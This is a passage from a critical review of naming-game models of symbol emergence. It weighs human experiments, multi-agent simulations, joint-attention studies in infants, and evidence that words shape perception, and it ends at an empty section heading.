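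Suppose a listener calls five circles "A" and five "B", and her first category contains all five As and one B. Her partner says "B" for a circle that she calls "A". The program in effect adds 0.1 to every count, so the estimates are about 1.1/5.5 = 0.20 for "B" and 5.1/5.5 = 0.93 for "A", and r is 0.20/0.93, or about 0.22. If that one B were in another category, r would be only 0.02.

Okumura and colleagues did not expect people to follow the rule exactly, because a listener might also accept a name out of respect for the partner. They therefore fitted a line with two free numbers:

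p(accept) = a × r + b

Someone who follows the rule exactly has a = 1 and b = 0, while someone who ignores how well a name fits has a = 0.

### How closely people followed the rule

Over all 1,800 decisions, a was 0.51 and b was 0.48. People accepted almost every name that the model gave a probability of 1, but also about half of those it gave a probability near 0. A slope this steep would be very unlikely if people had accepted names at a constant rate (p < 0.001).

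The results for individuals are less consistent. On the hard set, 18 of the 20 participants had a slope significantly above zero at the 5% level, but on the easy set only 12 did. Seven people had an intercept of about 1 on the easy set, so they accepted almost everything. They may have deferred to their partners, or the colors may have been so distinct that the partners already agreed. For three others, the slope and intercept were both exactly 0.5000, which could happen if the fitting program started at those values and the data did not change them. An earlier preprint by Okumura and colleagues listed highly significant slopes for almost everyone, including people whose slope was zero, so the published figures are the ones to use.

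The researchers also compared the rule with four simpler ones. They simulated each participant's decisions 100 times under each rule and counted how often the simulated decisions matched the real ones.

| Rival rule | Participants for whom the MH rule predicted significantly better |
|---|---|
| Accept at the person's own average rate | 14 of 20 |
| Consider only how well the new name fits | 20 of 20 |
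| Use the difference between the two fits, not their ratio | 19 of 20 |
| Accept 90% of the time if r is above 0.5, otherwise 10% | 20 of 20 |

On the pooled data, the MH rule predicted better than all four alternatives. The constant rate, which ignores the evidence, came second. For four people, it predicted significantly better than the MH rule did. Okumura and colleagues report significance levels for these comparisons but not the size of the differences, and with enough simulated runs even a small difference becomes significant.

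The comparison also barely tests the rule's most distinctive prediction, that a name that fits half as well should be accepted half the time. In this experiment r was rarely between 0.2 and 0.8, so the fitted line depends almost entirely on its two ends. The 90/10 rule probably fit the data worse because it predicts that people will refuse one in ten names that fit perfectly, which they hardly ever did.

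A simpler explanation could account for most of the result. The analysis includes decisions in which the speaker proposes the name that the listener already uses, so r is exactly 1 and the listener has no reason to refuse. Suppose a listener accepts every matching name and tosses a coin over every other name. If r is near 0 for most of the other names, the slope and intercept will both be about 0.5, which is almost exactly the fitted line. None of the rival rules covers this possibility. Analyzing only the decisions in which the two names differed would be a better test.

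The design makes this harder to rule out, because the categories and the names used the same five letters. A participant who treated a letter as both a category and a name would have a high r when the partner's letter matched and a low r when it didn't. Because the letters were fixed, participants also didn't have to invent signs or work out what sound their partner had made.

The experiment supports the claim that whether people accept a name depends on how they have sorted things themselves. This is not very surprising, since the instructions asked them to choose between their partner's name and their own to classify more accurately. The experiment is much weaker evidence that a pair reaches the pooled posterior, because Okumura and colleagues analyzed the decisions to accept or reject names, not whether the pairs' final names matched that posterior.

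The intercept is the main problem. A low slope on its own would do no harm, because a listener who accepts names at half the correct rate still ends up with the right distribution, only more slowly. But accepting half of the names that fit badly changes the distribution. Take the earlier worked example, in which the pooled evidence gives sign 1 a probability of 0.55 and all-acceptance gives it 0.75. If the fitted line holds for intermediate values of r, a human listener would accept sign 1 with probability 0.51 × 0.4 + 0.48 = 0.68 and sign 2 with probability 0.99. In the long run the listener would hold sign 1 with probability

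(0.75 × 0.68) / (0.75 × 0.68 + 0.25 × 0.99) ≈ 0.67

This is closer to copying the speaker than to combining the two people's evidence.

### People and a computer with different information

Both people in each 2023 pair also saw the same picture, so they had little information to combine. In *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025) replaced one person with a computer agent and gave the two players different information. They call this "co-creative learning" because neither player teaches the other the right answer.

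The objects were ten notched circles from three true categories. People saw them in gray, so they could see each circle's lightness, size and notch angle but not its color. The agent received the lightness and two numbers for the color. In each of 20 rounds, the players named every circle A, B or C. The agent proposed names the same way in every group. Depending on the group, it accepted the person's names by the MH rule, accepted all of them or rejected all of them.

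The researchers recruited 90 people online and analyzed data from 69 of them. They left out people who had been inactive or had not followed the instructions, for example by never changing a category or a name. This was a reasonable way to check that people took part properly, but it may also have removed some whose behavior fit the model badly.

The table gives the ARI at the start and end of the game, based on the person's categories and the computer's names. The last two columns show how much each player's names in the final five rounds overlapped with the names a program would choose from both players' observations. A value of 1 is a perfect match.

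| Agent's rule | Person's ARI | Computer's ARI | Person's overlap | Computer's overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MH rule (26 people) | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Accept everything (20) | 0.39 → 0.47 | −0.04 → 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reject everything (23) | 0.34 → 0.32 | −0.06 → 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The agent with the MH rule had the best final scores, but much of its improvement did not come from its human partner. An agent that rejected every name also improved from about zero to 0.40, probably by matching its own names to its own categories. The person's names can account for roughly the last 0.2. That gain was in the agent's names, not its private categories, which ended up about equally accurate under all three rules.

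In the 2025 version, Okumura and colleagues reported that the MH agent was significantly more accurate than the one that accepted everything (p = 0.046). In a 2026 revision, they used stricter tests that correct for the number of comparisons, and this advantage was no longer significant. The most reliable remaining difference is between the overlap scores of the MH agent and the agent that rejected everything. People improved by 0.05 with the MH agent and by 0.08 with the one that accepted everything, and their final scores did not differ significantly between groups. In the revision, Okumura and colleagues therefore do not claim that the MH rule works better than accepting everything.

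In simulations, accepting every name often did serious damage. It may have done less here because only the computer accepted every name, while the person could still refuse the computer's bad ones. The agent that rejected every name is also a questionable control because, as the researchers acknowledge, it may have frustrated people enough to change how they played.

People's decisions were closer to the rule than in 2023. The average slope was 0.65 and the average intercept 0.20, so they accepted about 20% of names with a predicted acceptance probability of 0 and 85% of those with a probability of 1. In the worked example, such a listener would hold sign 1 with probability 0.62, about a third of the way from pooling the evidence to copying the speaker. The cause of the lower intercept is unclear. People may defer less to a computer, but they also had different information, fewer letters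 and many more rounds.

### Tests by other researchers

Both experiments come from Taniguchi's group, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. Other researchers have asked different questions about how people and machines develop shared words. In an experiment reported in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (2026), Jones and colleagues tested people and AI models that handle both pictures and text. One player described an abstract shape, the other had to pick it out of ten, and both then learned whether the choice was right. Over 50 rounds, pairs of people and pairs of models became more accurate and used more consistent wording. Pairs made up of a person and a model did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the model to write short, humanlike descriptions. The results from Okumura's agent therefore can't be assumed to hold for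 AI models in general. That agent was a small statistical program designed for the naming game, and it had to agree on only three letters.

*Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) tested people on new items, which neither of Okumura's experiments did. In that study, 15 pairs of people and 15 pairs of a person and a language model learned an artificial language for pictures that varied in shape, color and number. After using it together in a referential game, the people labeled 27 pictures on their own, including 12 they had not seen before. A similar test after the naming game would show whether people had learned categories they could apply to new circles or had only agreed on letters for the old ones.

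### Joint attention and children's vocabulary

Research on infants bears on a different part of the theory, the assumption that joint attention comes before shared words. For *Capturing Joint Attention*, Sander, Çetinçelik and colleagues (2026) filmed 39 mothers playing with their 12-month-old children and measured joint attention in two ways. The first counted any time both looked at the same toy for at least half a second. The second required one partner to invite attention, the other to respond, and the inviter to acknowledge the response. Both measures predicted how many words the children said at 15 months, even after allowing for how many they said at 12 months and how often their mothers named things. The second measure, which required coordination, was the better predictor.

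This poses a difficulty for the naming game, which includes the shared object but not the awareness of sharing it. Taniguchi and colleagues concede that their model does not explain how people establish that awareness. If the awareness helps children learn words, it may do so by letting them work out what the speaker means, which the game's listener never has to do.

The evidence linking joint attention to vocabulary is also weaker than it once seemed. In *Developmental Relationships Between Early Vocabulary Acquisition, Joint Attention and Parental Supportive Behaviors*, Wengman and Forssman (2025) followed 70 Swedish children from 10 to 24 months of age. They measured whether the children looked where an experimenter pointed, and how often the children looked back and forth between the experimenter and a toy. Neither measure predicted later vocabulary on its own. How looking where the experimenter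 pointed related to the number of words a child understood depended on how supportive the parents were. Wengman and Forssman also cite a recent review in which most studies found no link between joint attention and language.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from how studies measure joint attention. Most treat gaze following as the sign of it, according to the review *Do the Eyes Have It?*, but an infant can follow someone's gaze without knowing that they are both looking at the same thing. Pointing has predicted later vocabulary better. In *The role of dyadic combinations of infants' behaviors*, infants who pointed more at around 9 to 11 months understood more words several years later.

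Even a reliable correlation would not establish the cause. *The Role of Attention in Dyadic Social Interaction* describes the hypothesis that joint attention helps because it keeps infants looking at an object for longer. If so, anything else that held their attention while someone named the object might work as well.

None of these studies tests the acceptance rule, which applies when a listener has one name for something and hears another. They count the words children know but don't record which words children hear and refuse. A more direct test could follow toddlers who call cows "dog" and have begun to hear "cow". If the rule is right, toddlers who already sort toy cows apart from toy dogs should switch to "cow" sooner.

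## From single names to groups, sentences and joint action

A toddler who learns "cow" hears it from many people, soon uses it in sentences, and may shout it to make someone look out of a car window. The basic MH naming game has only two agents, one-word names and no task beyond naming. Since 2023, researchers have extended it to groups, longer messages and shared tasks. Each extension loses something, usually the exact mathematics of the two-agent game or the requirement that agents start without a language.

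### Groups

In *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game*, Jun Inukai and colleagues extend the two-agent game to include a third agent's evidence by treating the first two agents as a single speaker. The two play the ordinary game about an object until the name they hold follows the posterior for their combined evidence. They then propose that name to the third agent, which accepts it with the usual probability, computed from its own evidence alone. The three can then act as the speaker for a fourth, and so on.

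Suppose three agents each have evidence that favors "bababa" over "dodo" by 3 to 1. Together, the first two reach odds of 9 to 1 and propose names to the third at those odds. The third agent's acceptance rule multiplies the odds by another 3, to 27 to 1, a probability of about 0.96. Someone who had all three agents' evidence would reach the same odds.

The proof is by induction. It starts from the two-agent game and shows that if the method is correct for a group of a given size, it is also correct for a group with one more member. But the result is exact only in the limit, because each inner group has to play long enough for its starting name to stop mattering. If every level repeats its exchanges T times, naming one object among N agents takes T^(N−1) exchanges, which is a billion for ten agents with T = 10.

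Inukai and colleagues therefore tried two shortcuts. In the first, T is 1, so the agents join the exchange one after another and each decides once whether to accept the offered name. In the second, only two agents at a time talk about an object, and the program keeps changing the pairs at random. They tested both shortcuts with four agents. The first test used an artificial world with five kinds of object. Each agent received one number per object and could not tell two of the kinds apart, and this pair was different for each agent. In the second test, each agent saw photographs of household objects taken from a different 90-degree range of angles. The table gives the ARI averaged over the four agents, followed by kappa.

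| Method | Artificial world | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Full recursive game | 0.91, 0.92 | 0.60, 0.99 |
| Single pass | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.59, 0.98 |
| Random pairs | 0.77, 0.77 | 0.56, 0.96 |
| No communication | 0.64, −0.02 | 0.54, −0.03 |
| All-acceptance | 0.01, 0.42 | 0.47, 1.00 |

The single pass did about as well as the full game. In a separate timing test, it took 77 seconds, compared with 3,178 for the full game. The proof does not cover the single pass, because after one pass the group's name still depends on the names its members held before. On the photographs, talking improved the categories only slightly, and in some conditions the improvement was smaller than the variation in scores between runs. Agents that accepted everything agreed perfectly on the photographs, but their categories were worse than those of agents that never talked.

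Random pairing is closer to how people talk, but it cannot pool a whole group's evidence in the same way. When two agents whose evidence each favors "bababa" by 3 to 1 talk, the exchange moves the listener toward their combined odds of 9 to 1. If the agents' categories stay fixed, the listener remains at 9 to 1 no matter which of these agents speaks next. Sixteen such agents would end up no more confident than two, although their combined evidence favors "bababa" by about 43 million to 1. Learning can spread evidence further, since the names an agent accepts affect the names it later proposes, but no proof covers this indirect effect.

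In November 2026, Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa reported 16 runs each for random pairs in groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents, using their world of four clusters. In 63 of the 64 runs, agents that talked sorted the objects better than agents that did not. On average, they did about as well as centralized programs. Larger groups were not consistently better than smaller ones. The example above would suggest this result, but larger groups also had little room to improve, because two agents' views together already identified most of the objects.

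These runs do not show whether a large group can create a vocabulary, because every agent began with the labels that one agent had given the objects. They do show that a group can improve its categories while using names it already shares. The runs had no control in which agents accepted every name, so they provide no evidence about whether the ability to refuse a name matters more or less in a large group.

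### Captions

*Metropolis-Hastings Captioning Game* (Matsui, Yamaki and colleagues, 2025) replaces the one-word name with a whole caption. Its two agents are vision-language models, which handle both pictures and text. One was trained on COCO, which pairs photographs with plain descriptions of the objects in them, and the other on CC3M, which pairs web pictures with the text that accompanied them online. The speaker writes a caption for a picture, and the listener accepts or rejects it by the usual rule. Each agent then trains on the captions it holds.

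The rule is only approximately correct for captions. An agent with 15 possible names can calculate its posterior over them and sample from that distribution. An agent cannot do this for every possible English sentence, so one network writes captions and another estimates how well a caption fits a picture. The speaker's terms cancel out of the acceptance formula only to the extent that these two networks agree.

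The researchers compared this game with a version in which the listener accepts every caption. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how many short word sequences a caption shares with human-written captions, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent and training | Its own kind of picture | Its partner's kind |
|---|---|---|
| COCO agent, before the game | 31.6 | 1.3 |
| COCO agent, accepting everything | 9.6 | 4.2 |
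| COCO agent, MH rule | 20.8 | 2.3 |
| CC3M agent, before the game | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| CC3M agent, accepting everything | 1.6 | 26.5 |
| CC3M agent, MH rule | 3.5 | 17.5 |

Agents that accepted everything learned the most of their partner's phrasing and forgot the most of their own. The MH rule gave a compromise between learning and forgetting. The MH agents did best on their partner's pictures when captions were scored on how well they fit the picture, without reference to human wording. In one case, the COCO agent described an invitation card with a bee on it as a white bird with flowers before the game. Afterward it wrote "vector illustration of a honeybee with the name and address", although neither "honeybee" nor "vector illustration" occurs in the COCO training captions.

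In a second experiment, Matsui and colleagues divided COCO's object categories between the agents, apart from "person", which both learned. The agents were scored from 0 to 1 on mentioning the right objects, and they started at 0.34 and 0.33. Playing the game raised their scores to 0.40 and 0.39, while accepting every proposal raised both to only 0.35. A model trained on the whole collection scored 0.48. The game is therefore a practical way to combine two models' knowledge, and afterward a user needs to run only one of them.

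It leaves out much of symbol emergence because both agents knew English before they started. Their grammar and nearly all of their word meanings came from people, and they negotiated only which English description suited a picture.

### Agents that see differently

In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026) replaced English with sequences of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The networks that write and interpret these tokens start with random weights. Only the vision networks are pretrained, and the researchers froze them so that communication could not change them. The agents learned from about 118,000 photographs and were tested on 5,000 others. Testing on new photographs makes the results more informative than most two-agent scores, which describe objects the agents had already named.

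The first agent always used the vision network DINOv2. The second used an identical network, a smaller version of DINOv2, or MAE, which learned by filling in missing parts of pictures. In the table, encoder similarity measures how closely the two networks agree about which photographs are alike. The third column shows how often one agent's message identified the right photograph out of ten for the other agent, where guessing would give 10%. The last column shows how much of the variation in the partner's visual features a simple program could predict from the message, after correcting for chance.

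| Second agent's vision network | Encoder similarity | Right photograph chosen | Variation predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical DINOv2 | 1.00 | 75.5% | 31% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 0.42 | 62.0% | 29% |
| MAE | 0.07 | 35.5% | 12% |

The moderate mismatch seems to have reduced the number of shared sequences more than it made each one less specific. The pair with the smaller DINOv2 had 39% fewer sequences in common than the identical pair, but each sequence applied to about as narrow a set of photographs. This is suggestive at best, since each pairing had only three runs. The agents with DINOv2 and MAE had far fewer common sequences, and each covered a wider mixture of objects.

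Their language also suited one of them better. Given a photograph and ten messages written by the MAE agent, the DINOv2 agent chose the right message 70% of the time. When the DINOv2 agent wrote the messages, the MAE agent chose the right one 48% of the time. Two agents can therefore share a sign system that reflects one agent's way of seeing more than the other's.

It is harder to tell how much of the decline comes from the mismatch. MAE may provide worse information for this task than DINOv2, in which case any pair that included it would do badly. Ochiai and colleagues did not test two agents with identical MAE networks, which would have been the obvious comparison.

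They did test something that the earlier two-agent simulations left out, which is acceptance rules between the two extremes. Using the pair with large and small DINOv2 networks, they compared five rules by how often a message picked out the right photograph:

| Acceptance rule | Right photograph chosen |
|---|---|
| MH rule | 62.0% |
| Listener's separate score for whether text and picture match | 38.3% |
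| Accept everything | 15.8% |
| Accept at random, as often as the MH agents did | 10.0% |
| Accept nothing | 9.8% |

Refusing the right proportion of messages helped only when the listener refused the ones that fit badly. The type of evidence also mattered, since the MH rule did much better than the matching score. Agents that accepted every message ended up with an average of only 3.5 different sequences, so they often agreed because they had so few to choose from.

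Still, this is weak support for the theorem behind the rule, because the approximation was very poor at first. The correlation between the scores of the network that wrote messages and the network that judged them started at −0.03 and rose to about 0.77. The early exchanges can hardly have sampled the pooled posterior, yet a useful language developed from them.

Longer messages are not sentences either. Five tokens, each chosen from 100, allow ten billion sequences, but the agents with large and small DINOv2 networks used only about 91 on average. They could have made as many distinctions with one token per message. *Symbol emergence as interpersonal cross-situational learning* (2023) comes closer to combining words. In that game, agents exchange several words about each scene and accept or reject each one separately. They also learn which aspect of the scene each word describes, such as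 an object or its color. An agent that knows "red" and "cup" from different scenes can then understand "red cup" without having heard the two words together.

### Messages that coordinate action

The naming game can also help agents decide what to do. The usual method treats planning as inference. The agent assumes that it will succeed and infers which plan would make success likely. Its model gives a plan with expected reward R a probability of success proportional to exp(R), so plans with higher expected reward become more probable once the agent assumes success.

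With two agents, the message m can be a shared cause of both plans, in the same way that a word was a shared cause of both agents' internal representations. If each message specifies one joint plan, then

p(m | both succeed) ∝ p(m) × exp(R_A(m)) × exp(R_B(m))

where R_A(m) and R_B(m) are the rewards that agents A and B expect if they both follow m. The speaker proposes messages in proportion to p(m) exp(R_speaker(m)). The listener accepts a new one with probability min(1, exp(R_listener(new) − R_listener(current))), without needing to know what the speaker wants.

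Suppose two people, Ann and Ben, are carrying a sofa past a table. Going left gives Ann a reward of 0 and Ben a reward of −2, because he has to squeeze along a wall. Going right gives Ann −1 and Ben 0. The total reward is −2 for left and −1 for right, so with an even prior the probability of "right" is exp(−1) / (exp(−1) + exp(−2)), or about 0.73. If Ben proposes "right" while Ann favors "left", she accepts with probability exp(−1), or about 0.37. Repeated exchanges therefore favor the plan with the better total, although neither of them calculates that total.

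Nakamura and colleagues applied control by inference to communicating agents in 2023. Yoshida and Taniguchi (2025), in *Reward-Independent Messaging for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods are difficult to combine with neural networks because they rely on random sampling. More recent systems still treat a message as a shared cause but learn by gradient descent.

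In *Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025), two simulated agents drew a star-shaped curve by moving a single point. Each agent controlled the point's speed along one diagonal. One agent sensed the point's horizontal position precisely but sensed only which interval its vertical position fell in, and the other agent had the reverse. The number of intervals was 8, 6, 2 or 1. With one interval, an agent could not directly sense that coordinate at all. In a comparison condition, both agents sensed everything.

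At every step, each agent produced a message of two numbers, which influenced its prediction of what would happen next. Training made the two agents' messages more similar for the same moment and less similar for different moments. Before acting, each agent compared its own messages from the last ten steps with its partner's and used whichever set better explained its own observations. This resembles the listener's choice in the naming game, except that the agent always takes the better option instead of choosing at random.

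For each setting, the agents learned from 2,000 example drawings of 200 steps each, and the researchers tested them on 100 drawings in each of three runs. When both agents could sense everything, communication made almost no difference. As the number of intervals fell, agents that had learned to communicate outperformed agents that had learned alone by a growing margin. With limited senses, a program that could read both agents' internal states did best. When the researchers switched off messages between agents trained to use them, performance dropped consistently only in the one-interval setting. With more intervals, the difference was mostly small compared with the variation between drawings.

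The separate agents' messages followed the point's path more closely than those of a centralized program with access to both agents. Nomura, Aoki and colleagues suggest that keeping agents' internal states private helps meaningful signs develop. But the centralized program also lacked the training term that pushed messages for different moments apart, which alone could explain the result. The agents learned their movements by imitating the example drawings, so they did not devise the joint plan themselves. The researchers think imitation limited the agents' coordination because the agents never experienced a failure during training.

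Yoshida and Taniguchi's agents use rewards only to learn which actions to choose. A separate part of each agent learns to send messages from which both agents can reconstruct what they have observed. In one task, only one of the two agents can see whether the state of the world is "left" or "right". Yoshida and Taniguchi report that their method does better than treating messages as ordinary actions, even when the sender gains nothing from being informative. In that case, a sender that learned its messages from its own reward would have no incentive to make them useful. The method succeeds because Yoshida and Taniguchi made sharing information a goal in itself, a choice they justify by describing human communication as innately altruistic.

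### Bodily states and emotion words

Two models from May 2026 apply the naming game to feelings. Both start from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion, which holds that the brain constructs emotions by categorizing bodily sensations, using concepts that people learn partly from each other. For example, a racing heart can become anxiety or excitement, depending on how the brain categorizes it.

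Zhang, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding*, gave two agents sights, sounds and simulated signals from inside the body, all in response to the same event. The agents formed emotion categories and exchanged names for them. Communication by the MH rule produced clearer categories and better agreement than either no communication or accepting every name. The agents still reached agreement when their bodies reacted differently. Communication mostly affected the signs and changed the underlying representations less, so two agents could both use "fear" for an event they represented differently.

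However, the model assumes that both agents' reactions to an event belong to one shared category. Two people may attend to the same large dog while one is frightened and the other delighted. They need different words for what they feel, so agreeing on one name would be a mistake.

In the second model, the agents regulate their bodies as well as sense them. Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii (2026), in *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model*, represent a body by its energy and temperature, each on a scale from 0 to 5. An agent can cool down, warm up, eat, play or sleep. Both agents prefer moderate energy, but one likes to be warm and the other cool. The speaker proposes one of 15 signs, the listener accepts it or uses its own, and the resulting sign determines the listener's action. If the listener uses its own sign, the speaker shifts its preferences toward the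 bodily state it would expect from that sign.

The agents' preferences moved toward each other and met about midway. At first, more and more signs came to mean cooling, warming or eating, because the agents kept correcting their temperature and using up energy. Once their preferences were similar, the agents needed less food, and some signs changed meaning from "eat" to "sleep".

The change of meaning is the more interesting result, because the agents' needs drove it. The compromise is almost built in, since the speaker's preferences give way whenever the listener refuses. The agents also share a single table that connects signs to actions, so they cannot interpret a sign differently from each other. A sign that leads only to eating or sleeping is more like a request than a word for an emotion.

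### Grammar, generations and conflict

None of these agents has developed a grammar through use. The captioning models took their grammar from English, and the agents that started without a language show no clear sign of one. Grammar lets word order or endings change the meaning of the same words, so that "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" describe different events. Agents would need this only if they talked about who did what to whom, and most of the games concern single objects or pictures. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa explicitly leave syntax and the evolution of word forms out of their model.

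The populations also have no generations. All the agents start together and stay until the end, so no newcomer has to learn the language from a limited number of examples. Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa cite iterated-learning experiments, in which each learner's output becomes the next learner's lesson, as evidence that such transmission can shape linguistic structure. They also cite research in which structure developed within one closed community. It is therefore unclear whether these populations need generations to develop grammar or only richer things to talk about. Change of meaning over generations is a separate problem. It happens when each group of children understands a word a little differently from their parents, which is different from a sign moving from "eat" to "sleep" within one pair of agents.

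Finally, the agents have no reason to deceive each other. Yoshida and Taniguchi give them different rewards but exclude direct competition, and note that free-riding and deceptive signals often prevent stable communication in simulations of agents with separate interests. The acceptance rule offers little protection against deception. In the sofa example, if Ann behaves as though going right cost her 3 instead of 1, the probability of going left rises from 0.27 to 0.73, which leaves Ben worse off. In the basic naming game, a fishmonger who keeps calling every fish "fresh" will eventually get the name accepted. People deal with such speakers by remembering who has misled them, but the listener in the naming game judges only the name.

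## How words change what an agent perceives

A word that spreads through a group may change how its members perceive things, as well as what they call them. This effect on perception is the more contentious part of the downward half of the micro-macro loop. *Collective predictive coding hypothesis* describes it metaphorically as language governing each agent's thoughts. The models assume the effect from the start because they treat the shared sign as a prior. Simulations can therefore show what follows from the assumption, but testing whether it holds for people requires human experiments.

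### A name as a prior

An agent that observes o and hears the sign w infers its internal representation z by Bayes' rule:

p(z | o, w) ∝ p(o | z) p(z | w)

The first factor measures how well z explains what the senses report. The second measures how common z is among the things called w. Cibelli, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference*, use the same calculation to model how people remember colors. (The Sapir-Whorf hypothesis holds that people's native language shapes how they think.) If both factors are bell curves, the best estimate is a weighted average of the stimulus and the typical member of the named category:

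z = [v_w / (v_w + v_o)] × o + [v_o / (v_w + v_o)] × μ_w

Here μ_w is the category's mean, v_w is its variance, and v_o is the variance of the sensory evidence. The less precise the senses are, the further the estimate moves toward the category's mean.

Two shades at 1.2 and 1.8 on some scale are 0.6 apart, but an agent with two categories, whose means are 0 and 3, can perceive them as closer or farther apart depending on their names. When the variances are equal, the agent perceives each shade halfway between its actual value and its category's mean. If the shades have different names, the agent perceives them at (1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6 and (1.8 + 3)/2 = 2.4, which is 1.8 apart. If both have the first name, it perceives them at 0.6 and 0.9, only 0.3 apart. Psychologists call this pattern categorical perception, in which things seem more different than they are when they belong to different categories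 and more alike when they belong to the same one.

The size of the effect depends on how uncertain the senses are.

| Sensory variance compared with the category's | Gap with different names | Gap with the same name |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1.08 | 0.48 |
| Equal | 1.80 | 0.30 |
| Three times | 2.40 | 0.15 |

Whether a name adds information about an object also depends on who chose it. A name from someone else does, because that person has looked at the object too. If the agent chose the name itself by looking at the object's shade, the name adds nothing to what the agent saw, and treating it as further evidence counts the same evidence twice. Such a name can still be useful later, because someone who has forgotten the exact shade of a curtain may remember having thought of it as green.

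### Vision and language in artificial agents

The formula describes the momentary effect of a name, but names can also have a lasting effect if they change how an agent's senses encode what it observes. *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) examines both this lasting effect and the influence of vision on language, using neural networks that played a referential game. Their world had 64 kinds of object, made from four colors, four sizes and four shapes, against varying backgrounds. The speaker sent three symbols from an alphabet of four, just enough to give each kind its own message. The listener then had to pick the target from three pictures.

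Ohmer and colleagues first trained each agent's vision network to recognize the 64 kinds of object, altering the training labels so that different networks emphasized different attributes. To emphasize color, they gave the correct kind 40% of the label's weight and divided the other 60% equally among the 15 other kinds of the same color. The label for a picture of a tiny red cylinder therefore gave 4% to each of the other red kinds, so the network came to represent red objects as similar. Other networks emphasized size, shape, or all three attributes. The researchers then froze the vision networks and let pairs of agents develop a language.

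The agents mostly talked about the attributes that their vision emphasized. Ohmer and colleagues scored messages by the fraction of the uncertainty about an attribute that they removed, so a message that reduces the uncertainty about color from 2 bits to half a bit scores 0.75. The average was 0.868 for the emphasized attributes and 0.468 for the others. When only one agent had altered vision, that agent influenced the language more as speaker than as listener. Even the unaltered networks had a strong bias toward color, perhaps because digital images already store red, green and blue as separate values. Other simulations that use ordinary vision networks may have the same bias, even if their designers didn't intend it.

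To test whether language changes perception, Ohmer and colleagues unfroze the vision network of an unaltered agent and trained it on the game and on object recognition at the same time. When its partner's messages were mostly about shape, the agent's vision became more sensitive to shape. The two agents' representations also became more alike, except when both had emphasized color from the start.

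The researchers then measured how closely the similarity between the network's representations of two objects correlated with the number of attributes the objects shared. The correlation was 0.439 before the game. Afterward, it averaged 0.518 for listeners that learned an existing language, 0.543 for listeners that helped develop a new one, and slightly more for speakers that helped develop one. Unaltered agents represented shape worst, and they improved most with partners that emphasized it, reaching a correlation of 0.558, compared with 0.525 with an unaltered partner.

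Ohmer and colleagues found that this improvement required the recognition task as well as the game. Without that task, messages still made vision more sensitive to the attributes they described, but the overall correlation did not rise. The agents' languages distinguished fewer kinds of object than the recognition task did, so a network trained only for the game could lose the other distinctions. Extra practice at recognition may also explain part of the gain, since the baseline was the network before the game, but it would not explain why some partners helped more than others. Ohmer and colleagues think their results probably overestimate the effect of language on human vision, which has many uses besides naming and recognizing things.

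They also worked out which kind of vision would survive if success in communication decided the matter. For every pairing of vision types, they calculated the average reward, r. A type t is evolutionarily stable if every other type t′ does worse with members of t than those members do with each other:

r(t, t) > r(t′, t)

On average, two types of agent met the condition for preventing a few newcomers with a different kind of vision from spreading: agents that emphasized all three attributes, which earned 0.968 with each other, and unaltered agents, which earned 0.959. Given the variation between runs, only the first type was reliably stable.

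Those agents might have had an advantage only because they emphasized more attributes. Ohmer and colleagues therefore designed three more games in which every agent emphasized two attributes. One attribute did not matter in each game, and the only stable type was the one that emphasized the two that did. This kind of analysis shows which types a population would keep once it had them, but not whether it would come to have them. Ohmer and colleagues also think people's vision is more likely to adapt to language within a lifetime than through biological evolution.

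### Which words an agent can learn

Vision that cannot adapt limits the words an agent can use. Vera (2026), in *Lexical Consensus*, taught words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", to simple learning programs that all used the same frozen vision network. Some words covered one kind of thing, such as frogs. Others covered two kinds, which the network represented as close together, moderately far apart or very far apart. A program saw five examples for each of three words and then had to name new pictures.

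| What each word covered | New pictures named correctly |
|---|---|
| One kind of thing | 94% |
| Two kinds, close together | 85% |
| Two kinds, moderately far apart | 65% |
| Two kinds, very far apart | 53% |

Guessing would give 33%, so even the strangest words were partly learnable. The program in the table averaged the examples of each word, which could be a poor way to learn a word that names two different things. But a program that stored every example separately did no better.

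Whether two kinds of thing looked alike mattered more than whether they were related in meaning. In a second experiment, with 100 kinds, Vera used a standard dictionary database to measure how closely two kinds were related. Programs named 88% of pictures correctly when a word covered two unrelated kinds that looked alike, and 82% when it covered two related kinds that looked different.

These figures come from programs learning alone. A word that individuals cannot learn reliably will presumably have trouble spreading through a group, but Vera tested sharing only with easy categories. In groups whose programs had learned from different examples, all the programs gave the same name to 93% of pictures without communication and 98% with it. Agreeing on words did not make their internal representations noticeably more similar, although the frozen vision network limited how much they could converge.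 When Vera added an adjustable layer to each program, random feedback brought their representations closer together than real agreement did.

People can also learn a category from a description, as in Harnad's zebra example. Angelo Cangelosi and Harnad simulated agents that learned categories through their own experience ("sensorimotor toil") and agents that could also learn from others' signals ("symbolic theft"). According to Ohmer and colleagues, toil alone changed which things the agents represented as similar, and learning from symbolic descriptions made their perception even more categorical. Descriptions from others can therefore change an agent's representations, but words are not the only cause of categorical perception. An earlier simulation by Harnad and others also found it in networks trained only to sort things into categories. This complicates comparisons of people who speak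 different languages, because they may also have had different practice at telling things apart.

### Russian blues and other colors

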